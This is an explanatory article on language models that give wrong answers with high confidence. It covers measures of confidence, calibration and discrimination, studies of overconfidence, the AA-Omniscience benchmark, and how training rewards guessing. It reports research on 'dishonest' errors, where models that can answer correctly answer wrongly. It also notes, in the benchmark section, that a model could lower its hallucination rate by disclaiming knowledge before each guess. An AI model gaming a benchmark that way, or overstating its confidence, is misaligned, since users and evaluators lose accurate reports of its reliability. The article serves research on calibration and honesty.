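# Confidently wrong answers from language models

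## What it means for a model to be confidently wrong

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. When people ask it questions, it can give a false answer with as much apparent confidence as a true one. Researchers call false but plausible output "hallucination". The term "confident error" is narrower. It means an answer, given at or above a specified level of confidence, that is either wrong or responds to a question the model should have challenged or declined.

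*Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) describes a leading model that was asked who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award, an engineering prize, in 2010. The model answered Geoffrey Hinton and said it was 93% sure, but the winner was Michio Sugeno. Hinton is a famous pioneer of neural networks, so the answer looks plausible to anyone who does not know the list of winners. It counts as a confident error if the threshold is 90% but not if it is 95%, so a count of confident errors means little unless the threshold is given.

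### How a model produces an answer

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Given some text, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Software then draws one token at random, weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) uses the example of asking who directed the film *Fight Club*. The software may draw "David" first and then, after the model runs on the longer text, "Fincher".

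A setting called temperature changes how likely each token is to be chosen. The software divides each token's score by the temperature before converting the scores into probabilities. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 1. The leading token gets 73% of the probability at temperature 1, 88% at temperature 0.5, and 62% at temperature 2, even though the model is the same in all three cases.

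### Five things that go by the name of confidence

| Kind of confidence | How one obtains it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | Read off the probability that the model's output distribution gives to the words of the answer | "David Fincher" has a probability of 75% |
| Stated confidence | Ask the model to report how likely its answer is to be right | "David Fincher, 75%" |
| Later self-assessment | Show the model its earlier answer and ask for a rating of it | "Likely" |
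| Agreement across samples | Put the same question many times and count how often the same answer returns | "David Fincher" in 95 runs of 100 |
| Assured tone | Judge from the wording | "It was certainly David Fincher" |

A model's later assessment of its own answer is a form of stated confidence, but it comes from a separate run and can differ from the number given with the answer.

These measures can give different results for the same answer. If samples are drawn from the model's own probabilities, the share that agree on a one-token answer approaches that answer's probability. The two measures can differ for longer answers because researchers often average the probability over the tokens. If the first token of a six-token name has a probability of 40% and each of the others 99%, the whole name will appear in about 38% of samples, yet the usual average (the geometric mean) is 85%. *DECK*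 (Chauhan, 2026) sorts wrong answers by these two measures and names the mismatches. It calls errors "drift" when the model gives a different wrong answer each time, always with high token probabilities, and "knotted" when it gives the same wrong answer each time with low token probabilities.

Answer probability also depends on the text before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers from five open models on four sets of questions and measured each answer's probability after different prompts. The answers and their correctness stayed the same, but the average probability was 15% after the bare question and 73% after the prompt that had produced the answer.

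Stated confidence is usually higher than answer probability. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found a gap of 25 to 60 percentage points between their averages on the same answers. Models also tend to state high, round numbers. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), stated confidence averaged 88%, and models that do not reason step by step gave a multiple of 5 in 91% of their reports. The confidence a model states can also depend on the form of the request. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five small models for a number from 0 to 100 and, separately, for one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea". The two sets of replies had a rank correlation of 0.13, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

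In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) showed four models their own earlier answers and asked them to choose one of ten confidence ratings, from "no chance" to "almost certain". The ratings correlated with answer probability at only about 0.3 to 0.4. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found that confidence also depends on whether an answer is presented as the model's or the user's. In one cluster of wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the answer was presented as the user's and as high as 60% when it was presented as the model's.

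Tone is the least precise measure of confidence, because readers disagree about what a hedge means. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026), native speakers of seven languages marked the range of confidence that each of 560 hedged answers conveyed. English readers' ranges were on average 23 points wide. Italian and Hindi speakers perceived more confidence in the weakest hedges than the others did, and Japanese speakers perceived less in the strongest ones.

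### Whether confidence has to be a belief

A person's 90% confidence in a claim is a state of mind, a degree of belief that philosophers call a credence. Keeling and Street ask whether researchers who describe a model's confidence literally mean that it has credences, whether models do have them, and whether the usual measurement methods could detect them.

They conclude that researchers generally do mean it literally. Many researchers say they want honest models, which report their own confidence faithfully, and they distinguish this from imitating a well-calibrated person. The distinction makes sense only if the model has something inside it to report.

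Keeling and Street find it plausible that language models have credences, or degrees of belief, but they find the evidence inconclusive. A small separate network that reads a model's internal activity can predict better than chance whether a statement is true, so the activity contains information about truth. But that information need not take the form of a belief, and even a belief-like marker of truth need not come in degrees.

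Keeling and Street also doubt two ways of measuring a model's confidence. A stated confidence is itself sampled, so any one report is just one of several the model could have given. Agreement across samples changes with the temperature and with software rules that exclude unlikely tokens. They accept that sampling at temperature 1 with no tokens excluded would remove this distortion, but they know of no mechanism that would make the resulting frequencies track a belief.

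Answer probability has a different problem, which is that it applies to tokens rather than to the proposition a belief is about. To estimate a model's credence from its answer to "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?", one could add the probabilities of "Yes", "sure", "absolutely" and other words that affirm. Irrelevant tokens such as "triangle" also get some probability, so one might then divide by the total for all the words that affirm or deny. That still leaves out "probably" and "unsure", which express different attitudes, and there is no obvious way to combine 70% on "Yes" and 12% on "probably" into one number. Rewording the question also changes the probabilities.

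A later experiment by Kumaran and colleagues bears on whether models have credences, since a credence should help explain what a model does. They gave Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, multiple-choice questions with an extra option to decline to answer. They compared the model's internal activity on questions where the best answer had far more probability than declining with its activity on questions where the margin was small. They then added or subtracted the difference while the model worked on 500 other questions. The model declined to answer 66.5% of the time under the strongest push toward low confidence and 7.0% of the time under the strongest push toward high confidence. This is good evidence that something inside the model governs whether it answers, but weaker evidence of a credence. The researchers identified the activity by the margin between answering and declining, so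 the push may have changed only the model's tendency to answer.

Researchers can study confident errors without deciding whether models have credences, or degrees of belief. They can compare the confidence scores attached to a model's answers with how often those answers are right, whatever the scores reflect inside the model. Whether a model has beliefs becomes important when someone accuses it of lying.

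### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. A single wrong answer cannot show that a model is miscalibrated, because that can only be judged over many answers. If the model that named Hinton is right on 93 of every 100 answers it gives with 93% confidence, its mistake was one of the seven expected errors.

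The usual summary of such a record is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by each bin's share of the answers, and a perfect score is zero. Chhikara measured an ECE of 0.45 for OpenAI's GPT-4o on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions that includes the one about the award, and 0.07 on the easier TriviaQA.

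Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

A model can do well on calibration and fail on discrimination, or the reverse. Here are five invented answers from each of two models:

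| Answer | Model A, confidence | Model A, result | Model B, confidence | Model B, result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | right | 95% | right |
| 2 | 60% | right | 95% | right |
| 3 | 60% | right | 95% | right |
| 4 | 60% | wrong | 85% | wrong |
| 5 | 60% | wrong | 85% | wrong |

Model A gives 60% every time and is right 60% of the time, so its ECE is 0. Its right and wrong answers always tie, so its AUROC is 0.5. Model B always gives its right answers a higher number than its wrong ones, so its AUROC is 1. But its ECE is 0.37, because the three-fifths of its answers given at 95% are all right (a gap of 0.05) and the two-fifths given at 85% are all wrong (a gap of 0.85). Model A's number is accurate but doesn't help a user choose which answers to check. Model B's numbers are misleading at face value, but a user who had learned to accept only answers above 90% would make no mistakes. Rescaling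 could correct Model B's numbers, but it can't make Model A's separate right answers from wrong ones, because they are all the same.

Something close to Model A occurs in practice. Ghosh and colleagues adjusted each measure of confidence to fit the models' record, then compared the measures on 842 questions of fact and mathematics, of which the models got 28% right. Stated confidence had a lower calibration error than agreement across samples (0.037 against 0.070) because it stayed near the overall success rate. But agreement across samples did twice as well on resolution, which measures how far a score separates easy cases from hard ones.

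### Three error rates that studies confuse

Suppose that a model answers 1,000 questions and that 90% is the level for counting an answer as confident.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or above | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Below 90% | 160 | 240 | 400 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

There are 60 confident errors, and one can divide them by three different totals:

- Confident errors among all answers: 60 of 1,000, or 6%.
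- Errors among confident answers: 60 of 600, or 10%.
- Confident errors among all errors: 60 of 300, or 20%.

Under a policy of trust keyed to confidence, a user believes a model's answer when its confidence is high and checks or discards it when it is low. The 10% is the figure that matters to this user, who accepts 600 answers, 60 of them false. The policy's coverage is the share of questions whose answers pass the confidence threshold, here 60%.

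The other two rates can mislead this user. Suppose a new version of the model corrects all 240 hesitant errors, still gives those answers with less than 90% confidence, and changes nothing else. The share of errors that are confident rises from 20% to 100%, even though the model has improved a great deal and the user who trusts only confident answers faces the same 10% risk as before.

Published rates of confident error also need careful reading. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) gave three AI systems 60 cases in Indian contract law and counted the wrong verdicts stated with a confidence of 9 or 10 out of 10. They report rates of 31.7% for Meta AI (19 cases), 15.0% for Perplexity (9) and 6.7% for ChatGPT (4). These are percentages of all 60 cases, although the abstract describes them as percentages of incorrect verdicts. To decide whether to believe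 a verdict that Meta AI rates at 9, a lawyer would need to divide the 19 by the number of all its verdicts rated 9 or above.

Other studies report confident errors as a share of all the errors they examine. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) does so for models from six leading companies. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) does so only for errors that a model makes even though it can produce the right answer, and reports that between 9% and 43% of these came with high certainty. Neither study's percentage is the chance that a given confident answer is wrong.

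### When an answer is worth accepting

How high the threshold should be depends on what is at stake. Let a right answer gain the user G and a wrong one cost L, and let declining the answer bring neither gain nor loss. If the probability that the answer is right is p, then accepting it is worth, on average,

p × G − (1 − p) × L.

This is more than zero when p × (G + L) is greater than L. So the user should accept the answer only when

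p > L / (G + L).

In a pub quiz where a right answer earns a point and a wrong one loses a point, the threshold for answering is 1/2, so an answer at 93% confidence is well worth giving. If a nurse asks about a drug dose, a right answer saves a minute with the reference book, and a wrong one does, say, 999 times as much harm as that minute is worth. The threshold is then 999/1,000, or 99.9%, so the nurse should check the book rather than rely on an answer at 93%. If declining to answer also does some harm C, because there is no book or no time, the threshold falls to (L − C) / (G + L), where G is the gain from a right answer and L is the loss from a wrong one.

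The rule assumes that p is the real chance of being right. A user has only the model's confidence to put in its place, and the substitution is safe only as far as that confidence is calibrated near the threshold. (Trust keyed to confidence also faces philosophical objections, which better calibration would not by itself remove.)

The same rule can test whether a model's stated confidence matches its decisions to answer or pass. Ghosh and colleagues offered their models one point for a right answer, a loss of two points for a wrong one and nothing for a pass, so a model should answer when its confidence is above 2/3. When asked 15,000 times to state their confidence from 0 to 100, the models replied with 90 or more 13,121 times. They should have answered all of those questions, but they passed 26.8% of the time.

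One can also infer a penalty for wrong answers from a model's choices about when to answer. In the experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer when its answer probability, after calibration, was about 77%. This is consistent with a penalty for a wrong answer that is a little over three times the reward for a right one. However, the prompt advised that it is "better to be safe than sorry", so the figure describes the model under that instruction.

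*BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) builds a measure of confidence from the acceptance rule. It sets the gain at 1 and the loss at t / (1 − t), which makes the threshold t, and averages the results over all thresholds from 0 to 1. A right answer with stated confidence s then scores s, and a wrong one scores s + ln(1 − s). The Hinton answer would score −1.73 at its stated confidence of 93%, but would have scored −0.32 at 60%. The penalty grows without limit as confidence in a wrong answer approaches 100%. ECE and ranking measures can both miss a few wrong answers given at 99% confidence, because ECE is an average that a few answers hardly change, and ranking measures depend only on the order of the confidence levels.

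### Lies, cautious guesses and unsettled questions

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false, usually made in order to deceive. Nothing suggests that the model that named Hinton had the right name available. The errors that Simhi and colleagues studied come closer to lying. They first checked that a model consistently answered a question correctly when asked directly, then found prompts with the same meaning but different wording that led it to answer wrongly. They call these errors "dishonest", in the narrow sense that the output does not match what the model has stored. Their experiment shows that the model could give the right answer, but not that it aimed to deceive, since a wording that merely disrupts the model's recall would produce the same result.

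A cautious guess can be just as false as a confident error. If the model had named Hinton with 30% confidence, it would still have been wrong, but a user applying the acceptance rule would have looked the name up for all but the most trivial purposes. A calibrated model should be wrong on 70% of the answers it gives with 30% confidence.

When a question has no settled answer, giving a definite one is an error. In their legal test, John and colleagues asked whether a 2018 change to Indian law applies to contracts made before it. India's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that it did not, but recalled that judgment in late 2024. A good reply would say that the question is unsettled, and a firm verdict with a confidence rating of 9 out of 10 is a confident error whichever way it goes. The prompt contributed to this error by telling each system to act as a senior judge and deliver a definitive verdict.

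The answer key may also be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a multiple-choice science question for which the key gives B and all four models tested chose D. Either the models or the key could be mistaken. Regrading can change the totals considerably. When *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* applied a second, provisional grading, fewer answers counted as wrong, and the share of wrong answers stated with confidence above 80 fell to about 50%.

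## How well confidence tracks accuracy in current models

When a model states higher confidence in an answer, the answer is more likely to be right. But stated confidence is too high on average, and how much too high depends heavily on how hard the questions are.

### Too sure on hard questions, not sure enough on easy ones

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, by Michael, BenShushan, Bien and Moore, tested 11 models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Meta. None of them is a leading model today. The study was preregistered, meaning the researchers committed to a set of analyses in advance. The models answered 79% of the questions correctly, but their stated confidence averaged 88%.

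The gap varies widely across the six question sets. The figures below are averages over the 11 models.

| Question set | Task | Questions | Stated confidence | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT-EN | Questions about a reading passage | 173 | 82% | 94% | −12 |
| SciQ | Multiple-choice science questions | 995 | 91% | 96% | −5 |
| LifeEval | Guess a person's age at death | 751 | 61% | 53% | +7 |
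| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 2,503 | 92% | 82% | +10 |
| HaluEval | Rate a ready-made answer, false about half the time | 1,790 | 69% | 52% | +17 |
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from a law school entrance test | 86 | 84% | 59% | +25 |

Weighting these sets by their number of questions gives lower averages than the study's headline figures, 81% confidence and 72% accuracy, but the same nine-point gap.

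The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and most overconfident on the logic puzzles. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect, and they have known since the 1970s that people show it too.

The same questions can be easy for one model and hard for another. Four of the models got more than 95% of the logic puzzles right, and the other seven got between 29% and 45%. On the same 86 puzzles, OpenAI's o3 was right 97% of the time with an average confidence of 82%, while Meta's Llama 3.1 70B was more confident, averaging 90%, but was right only 38% of the time.

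Among newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 had the largest failure, on HaluEval. The prompt presented ready-made answers as the model's own and asked for the probability that each was correct. Claude Sonnet 4 gave an average of 96%, but only 52% of the answers were correct. The framing may have contributed, since other research has found that models rate an answer more highly when they identify it as their own.

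Answer probability did not solve the problem. Michael and colleagues could obtain it for three models, and it tended to be even higher than stated confidence. The models had written out their reasoning before answering, and once a model has written that the answer should be C, the token "C" is almost certain to follow.

### LifeEval, a test with known probabilities

The sets in the table differ in topic and format as well as in difficulty, so the comparison between them cannot show that difficulty is responsible. Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval to vary the difficulty while keeping the task the same. Each question works as follows:

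1. The prompt gives a person's sex and an age that the person has already reached. It asks how old the person will be at death, and how certain the model is that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.
2. The model replies with an age and a probability. For an American man who has lived at least 25 years and a margin of 5 years, it might reply with 78 and 35%.
3. The researchers calculate the true probability that such a man dies between 73 and 83, using life tables from the US Social Security Administration.
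4. They subtract the true probability from the stated one. A positive result means overconfidence.

The calculation in the third step adds up the chance of death at each age within the margin. If the guess is k and the margin is r, the true probability is

p = Σ Sᵢ × qᵢ, summed over every age i from k − r to k + r,

where Sᵢ is the chance that a person of the given sex and starting age lives to age i, and qᵢ is the chance that someone who has reached age i dies at that age. Suppose, in round invented numbers, that 60% of men who reach 25 also reach 78, and that 5% of men aged 78 die within the year. Age 78 then adds 3 percentage points to the total.

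LifeEval provides a true probability for every reply, so researchers can show that even a single confidence figure is too high, which they can't do with an ordinary factual question.

When the margin was one year, the models stated an average confidence of 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. When the margin was 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the true probability was 92.0%. From the hardest version to the easiest, the true probability rose by 82 points and the models' stated confidence rose by 46, little more than half as much as it should have.

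Differences in knowledge explain little of the variation in the models' confidence. Ten of the 11 models guessed within the margin between 53% and 55% of the time, and the best possible guesses would have done so 56.8% of the time. Claude Haiku 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost equally accurate, but Haiku's confidence averaged 80% and Gemini's averaged 53%.

The clearest division was between reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, and ordinary chat models:

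| LifeEval result (average) | Five reasoning models | Six chat models |
|---|---|---|
| True probability of the guess being within the margin | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation between stated confidence and true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Increase in overconfidence per unit of difficulty | 0.17 | 0.73 |

The last row measures the hard-easy effect. Difficulty is 1 minus the probability that the best possible guess is correct. A model would score about 0 if its confidence fell by as much as difficulty rose, and about 1 if its confidence stayed the same at every difficulty. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996, so it was about as confident on nearly impossible questions as on easy ones.

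Reasoning may not have caused the improvement. The prompt asked all the models, including the chat models, to reason briefly before answering, and the two groups differ in size and age as well as in training. Some models may also have memorised the life tables. An AI judge found clear use of specific values from the tables in about 71% of the replies from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in 50% of those from o3. But memorisation cannot be the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 also had lower calibration errors than any chat model, and the judge found such values in fewer than 1% of their replies.

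The advantage also did not extend to every task. On the logic puzzles, the same two Claude models were right 42% and 45% of the time, but their average confidence was 81% and 71%.

### How a noisy signal produces the hard-easy effect

An imperfect match between a model's confidence and the difficulty of each question is enough to produce the hard-easy effect, even if the model is perfectly calibrated overall.

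Suppose that half of a model's questions are easy, with a 90% chance of a right answer, and half are hard, with a 40% chance. The model has no direct knowledge of which is which, but it has an internal cue that identifies the type correctly 80% of the time. When the cue indicates an easy question, the chance of a right answer is

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%.

When the cue indicates a hard question, the chance is

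0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 90% = 50%.

Suppose a model gets 90% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones right, and is asked equal numbers of each. It judges difficulty from a cue that is right four times out of five. If it states 80% confidence when the cue indicates an easy question and 50% when it indicates a hard one, it is perfectly calibrated, and its average confidence equals its overall accuracy of 65%. But because the cue is sometimes wrong, the model's confidence averages 74% on the easy questions, which is 16 points too low, and 56% on the hard ones, which is 16 points too high.

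Michael and colleagues attribute the effect in language models mainly to accuracy changing more with difficulty than confidence does. Average overconfidence therefore depends partly on the test. The same model will look overconfident on a set of mostly hard questions and underconfident on a set of easy ones, so the nine-point gap is not a fixed property of the 11 models.

But this explanation fits LifeEval less well. Each question states the margin allowed for guessing an age at death, so the model has direct evidence that a guess to within one year is hard. The chat models' confidence still fell far too little as the margin narrowed, which suggests that they failed to use information they had. Training may also push stated confidence upward, for instance if human raters prefer assured answers.

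Even the harmless kind of noise matters to someone who relies on the confidence figures. If a specialist asks the calibrated model in the example only hard questions, the answers it gives with 80% confidence will be right 40% of the time.

### Models compared with people

People also tend to be overconfident, and like chat models they usually report confidence in round numbers. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared human volunteers with four chatbots, including versions of ChatGPT and Gemini. Both groups were asked to predict American football results and Oscar winners, identify sketches in a drawing game, and answer questions about trivia and university life.

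The chatbots and the volunteers were both overconfident overall, and the chatbots' confidence was, if anything, slightly more accurate. The researchers asked for estimates of performance before and after the task, and the main difference was in how those estimates changed. People who had done worse than they expected usually lowered their estimates, though not by enough, while ChatGPT and Gemini often did not lower theirs. In the drawing game, Gemini recognised on average fewer than one of the 20 sketches, but afterwards estimated that it had recognised about 14.

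These chatbots are now old, and the result may not hold for their successors. Per-question confidence scores would miss this kind of error, since a model can give reasonable confidence on individual questions and still be unable to estimate how well it did overall.

### A more favourable result on trivia

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi et al., September 2026) reported that stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones very well. DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 100 TriviaQA questions and gave a confidence figure with each answer. The AUROC was 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Claude, and calibration was also good, with expected calibration errors of 0.029 and 0.048 respectively. Agreement with three further samples predicted correctness much less well, with AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.790.

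This is consistent with the hard-easy effect, because the two models got 91% and 92% of the questions right, so high confidence was usually justified. GPT-4o was also far better calibrated on TriviaQA than on harder factual questions. But the AUROC figures show that the two models' confidence also tended to be lower on the few answers they got wrong.

However, DeepSeek gave only nine wrong answers and Claude only eight. Each of DeepSeek's errors determines a ninth of its AUROC, so if one had moved from the bottom of the confidence ranking to the top, the score would have fallen by 0.11.

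The result also depends on regrading. Automatic scoring against the answer key put accuracy at 86% and 88%. Meyer and colleagues then checked every answer marked wrong, accepted four from DeepSeek and three from Claude, and dropped a disputed question about the origin of French fries. In one case, the answer key listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, but the model's answer of eight was correct. The corrections were reasonable, because a right answer marked wrong looks like a confident error. But they describe no similar check of the answers marked right, so any wrong answers among those would have gone uncorrected.

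Rewording the request for a confidence rating also changed the ratings. The researchers showed each model its original answers and asked it to rate them again, using two prompts with the same meaning as the first self-assessment prompt. One asked for the probability of being right on a scale from 0 to 100, and the other for the probability of being wrong. The ratings moved by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. With an 80% confidence threshold for accepting answers, the new wording changed the decision on 4% to 9% of them. For Claude, it also lowered the AUROC from 0.959 to 0.927 with one prompt and 0.909 with the other.

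In a second test, which used longer text, DeepSeek wrote five factual claims about each of 20 people and gave a confidence for each claim. Of the 88 claims that could be checked against Wikipedia, 83 were supported and five were contradicted. Average confidence was 92% for the supported claims and 83% for the contradicted ones, one of which had a confidence of at least 90%. Five errors are too few to estimate a rate, but if the contradicted claims were all close to their average, accepting only claims above 80% would have screened out few of them.

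### When the leading models answer and when they decline

The strongest models of late 2026 have been tested on AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the firm Artificial Analysis. It measures how often a model answers factual questions correctly and how often it gives a wrong answer when it could have declined to answer, but it does not collect confidence figures.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of the benchmark, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. An AI agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources and kept those that were hard for existing models. Models take the test without documents or search tools, and are told in the prompt that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

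Another model then sorts the replies into four classes. One question asks for the heating value of a type of coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The reply "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct because it lacks the decimal, and "28.0" is incorrect. A reply that the model is not certain counts as not attempted. The benchmark reports three figures:

- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
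- The net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly, so it runs from −100 to 100. Declining costs nothing.
- The "hallucination rate" is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals.

A hallucination rate of 60% means that the model gave a wrong answer to 60% of the questions it failed to get right, not that 60% of all its answers are false.

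Someone deciding whether to believe an answer needs a different figure, the share of attempted answers that are wrong. One can derive it from the other two. Let a be the accuracy and h the hallucination rate. The model fails to get a share 1 − a of the questions right, and gives wrong answers to h(1 − a) of them all. If there are no partial answers, it attempts a + h(1 − a) of the questions, so the error rate among attempted answers is

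h(1 − a) / (a + h(1 − a)).

The two measures can rank models in different orders. The table applies the formula to four models from the benchmark's launch in November 2025. Jackson and colleagues give the accuracy figures and most of the hallucination rates. The hallucination rate for Claude 4.1 Opus comes from the launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025).

| Model (version 1) | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Attempted answers that are wrong |
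|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 58% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 56% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had by far the lowest hallucination rate of the four models, but the answers it gave were the most likely to be wrong. Although it declined most of the questions it could not answer correctly, it got so few right that its wrong answers still outnumbered its correct ones. GPT-5's hallucination rate was three times as high, but its answers were slightly more likely to be correct.

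By September 2026, models knew far more of the answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured an accuracy of 67.2% and a hallucination rate of 72.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 on version 1, against 65.4% and 63.6% for Claude Fable 5. The formula gives almost the same error rate among attempted answers for both, 26.2% and 25.2%, although the hallucination rates suggest that the newer model was much less cautious. The Fable models guessed at least as readily as most of the launch models, but their answers were much more likely to be right because they had fewer questions left to guess on.

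Partial answers make little difference to the error rate. Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions and answered 23.8% of all questions wrong, so its error rate on attempted questions is 25.5% when partial answers count as attempts.

### Scores in November and December 2026

Artificial Analysis replaced the benchmark with version 1.1 in October 2026. The new version has 3,000 questions, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The firm removed questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower as a result. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51% on version 1, down from 92% for its predecessor. GPT-6.2 Astra has a rate of 59% on version 1.1, but scores from the two versions are not comparable, so the higher rate does not show that the newer model guesses more.

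Claude Fable 5.2, at its maximum effort setting, ranks first in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* for both accuracy (79%) and net score (67). The difference between the two implies that about 12% of its responses were incorrect, which corresponds to a hallucination rate of roughly 57% and an error rate of about 13% among attempted answers.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports hallucination rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Astra's accuracy is second only to Fable 5.2's, so its error rate among attempted answers must be at least about 13%. If its accuracy were 70%, that error rate would be 20%.

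Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, have the lowest hallucination rates, both 4%. Their answers would be more reliable than Fable 5.2's if they answered more than about 21% of all questions correctly. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third with a rate of 8%. If a model like this answered only 3% of all questions correctly, 72% of its attempted answers would be wrong despite the low hallucination rate.

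These percentages don't measure how often models are confidently wrong, because a model can answer without being confident. The benchmark scores a wrong answer the same whether the model would have put its chance of being right at 55% or 99%. As in the pub quiz, a model gets the best net score on average by answering whenever its chance of being right is above 50%, so the score rewards some hesitant guesses. A model that followed this policy perfectly would still give many wrong answers, but if it reported its confidence honestly, it would warn the user about most of them.

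The benchmark can also miss what a model knows. The grading instructions for version 1 include a question about who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment. The sample reply states that the model does not know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. This reply counts as not attempted, even though Ginet is the right answer. The same reply with two wrong names would also have gone unpenalized, so a model could lower its hallucination rate by admitting ignorance before each guess.

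## Why training makes models sound sure when they are wrong

Developers train a language model in two phases. The first produces a base model, which has learned only to predict text. The second, called post-training, uses example answers, preferences and rewards to turn the base model into an assistant. Models make up facts because they learn to predict text, and they do so with high confidence in large part because of post-training.

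### Errors that come from predicting text

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that a base model would produce false statements even if its training text contained none. Their main example is birthdays. In an earlier version, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

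A model can learn spelling and grammar because they follow rules that recur in millions of sentences. Birthdays follow no such rules, so if the training text doesn't give a person's birthday, a model can do no better than spread its probability over 365 dates, 364 of which are wrong.

The model could avoid the error by answering "I don't know." But text prediction rewards a model for matching what people write, and people who write "she was born on" usually give a date next, so a base model does too.

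Kalai and colleagues use the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text to estimate how often a base model will make errors. The idea goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing. Suppose the text contains 1,000 statements of birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday appears nowhere else. If someone removed one statement at random, there would be a 20% chance that the remaining text no longer gave that person's birthday. A new question drawn from the same source is like the removed statement, so there is about a 20% chance that it asks for a birthday the model has never seen. The base model should therefore get at least about 20% of such questions wrong. Models rarely make mistakes about the capitals of countries, which appear in the text many times.

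The formal result includes some corrections. Let s be the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, N the number of examples, and m the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where δ measures how far the model departs from a weak form of calibration. With s at 20%, 364 wrong dates, 100 million examples and δ at zero, the error rate is at least 18%. The proof assumes that each fact is random, unrelated to the others and always written in the same way.

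A more general theorem covers other kinds of error. Anyone can use a language model to classify statements by accepting those it gives more than a certain probability and rejecting the rest. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated model generates errors at least about twice as often as this method misclassifies statements, if possible errors far outnumber valid statements. Whatever makes true and false statements hard to tell apart will therefore also cause errors in what the model writes. One cause is the lack of a pattern to learn. Another is a model poorly suited to the task. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", perhaps because it reads tokens rather than letters, while a reasoning model that spelled out the word counted correctly. Real training text also contains mistakes, which add further errors.

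False answers are still avoidable in a finished product. A program that looked up answers in a fixed database and otherwise said "I don't know" would never invent a birthday, although it would be very bad at predicting text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* also argues that models can abstain when they are uncertain. Post-training could teach them to do so.

### Tests that reward guessing

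Kalai and colleagues argue that post-training has not solved the problem because developers choose models and training methods by their scores on tests that reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so the best strategy is always to guess. Even a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average.

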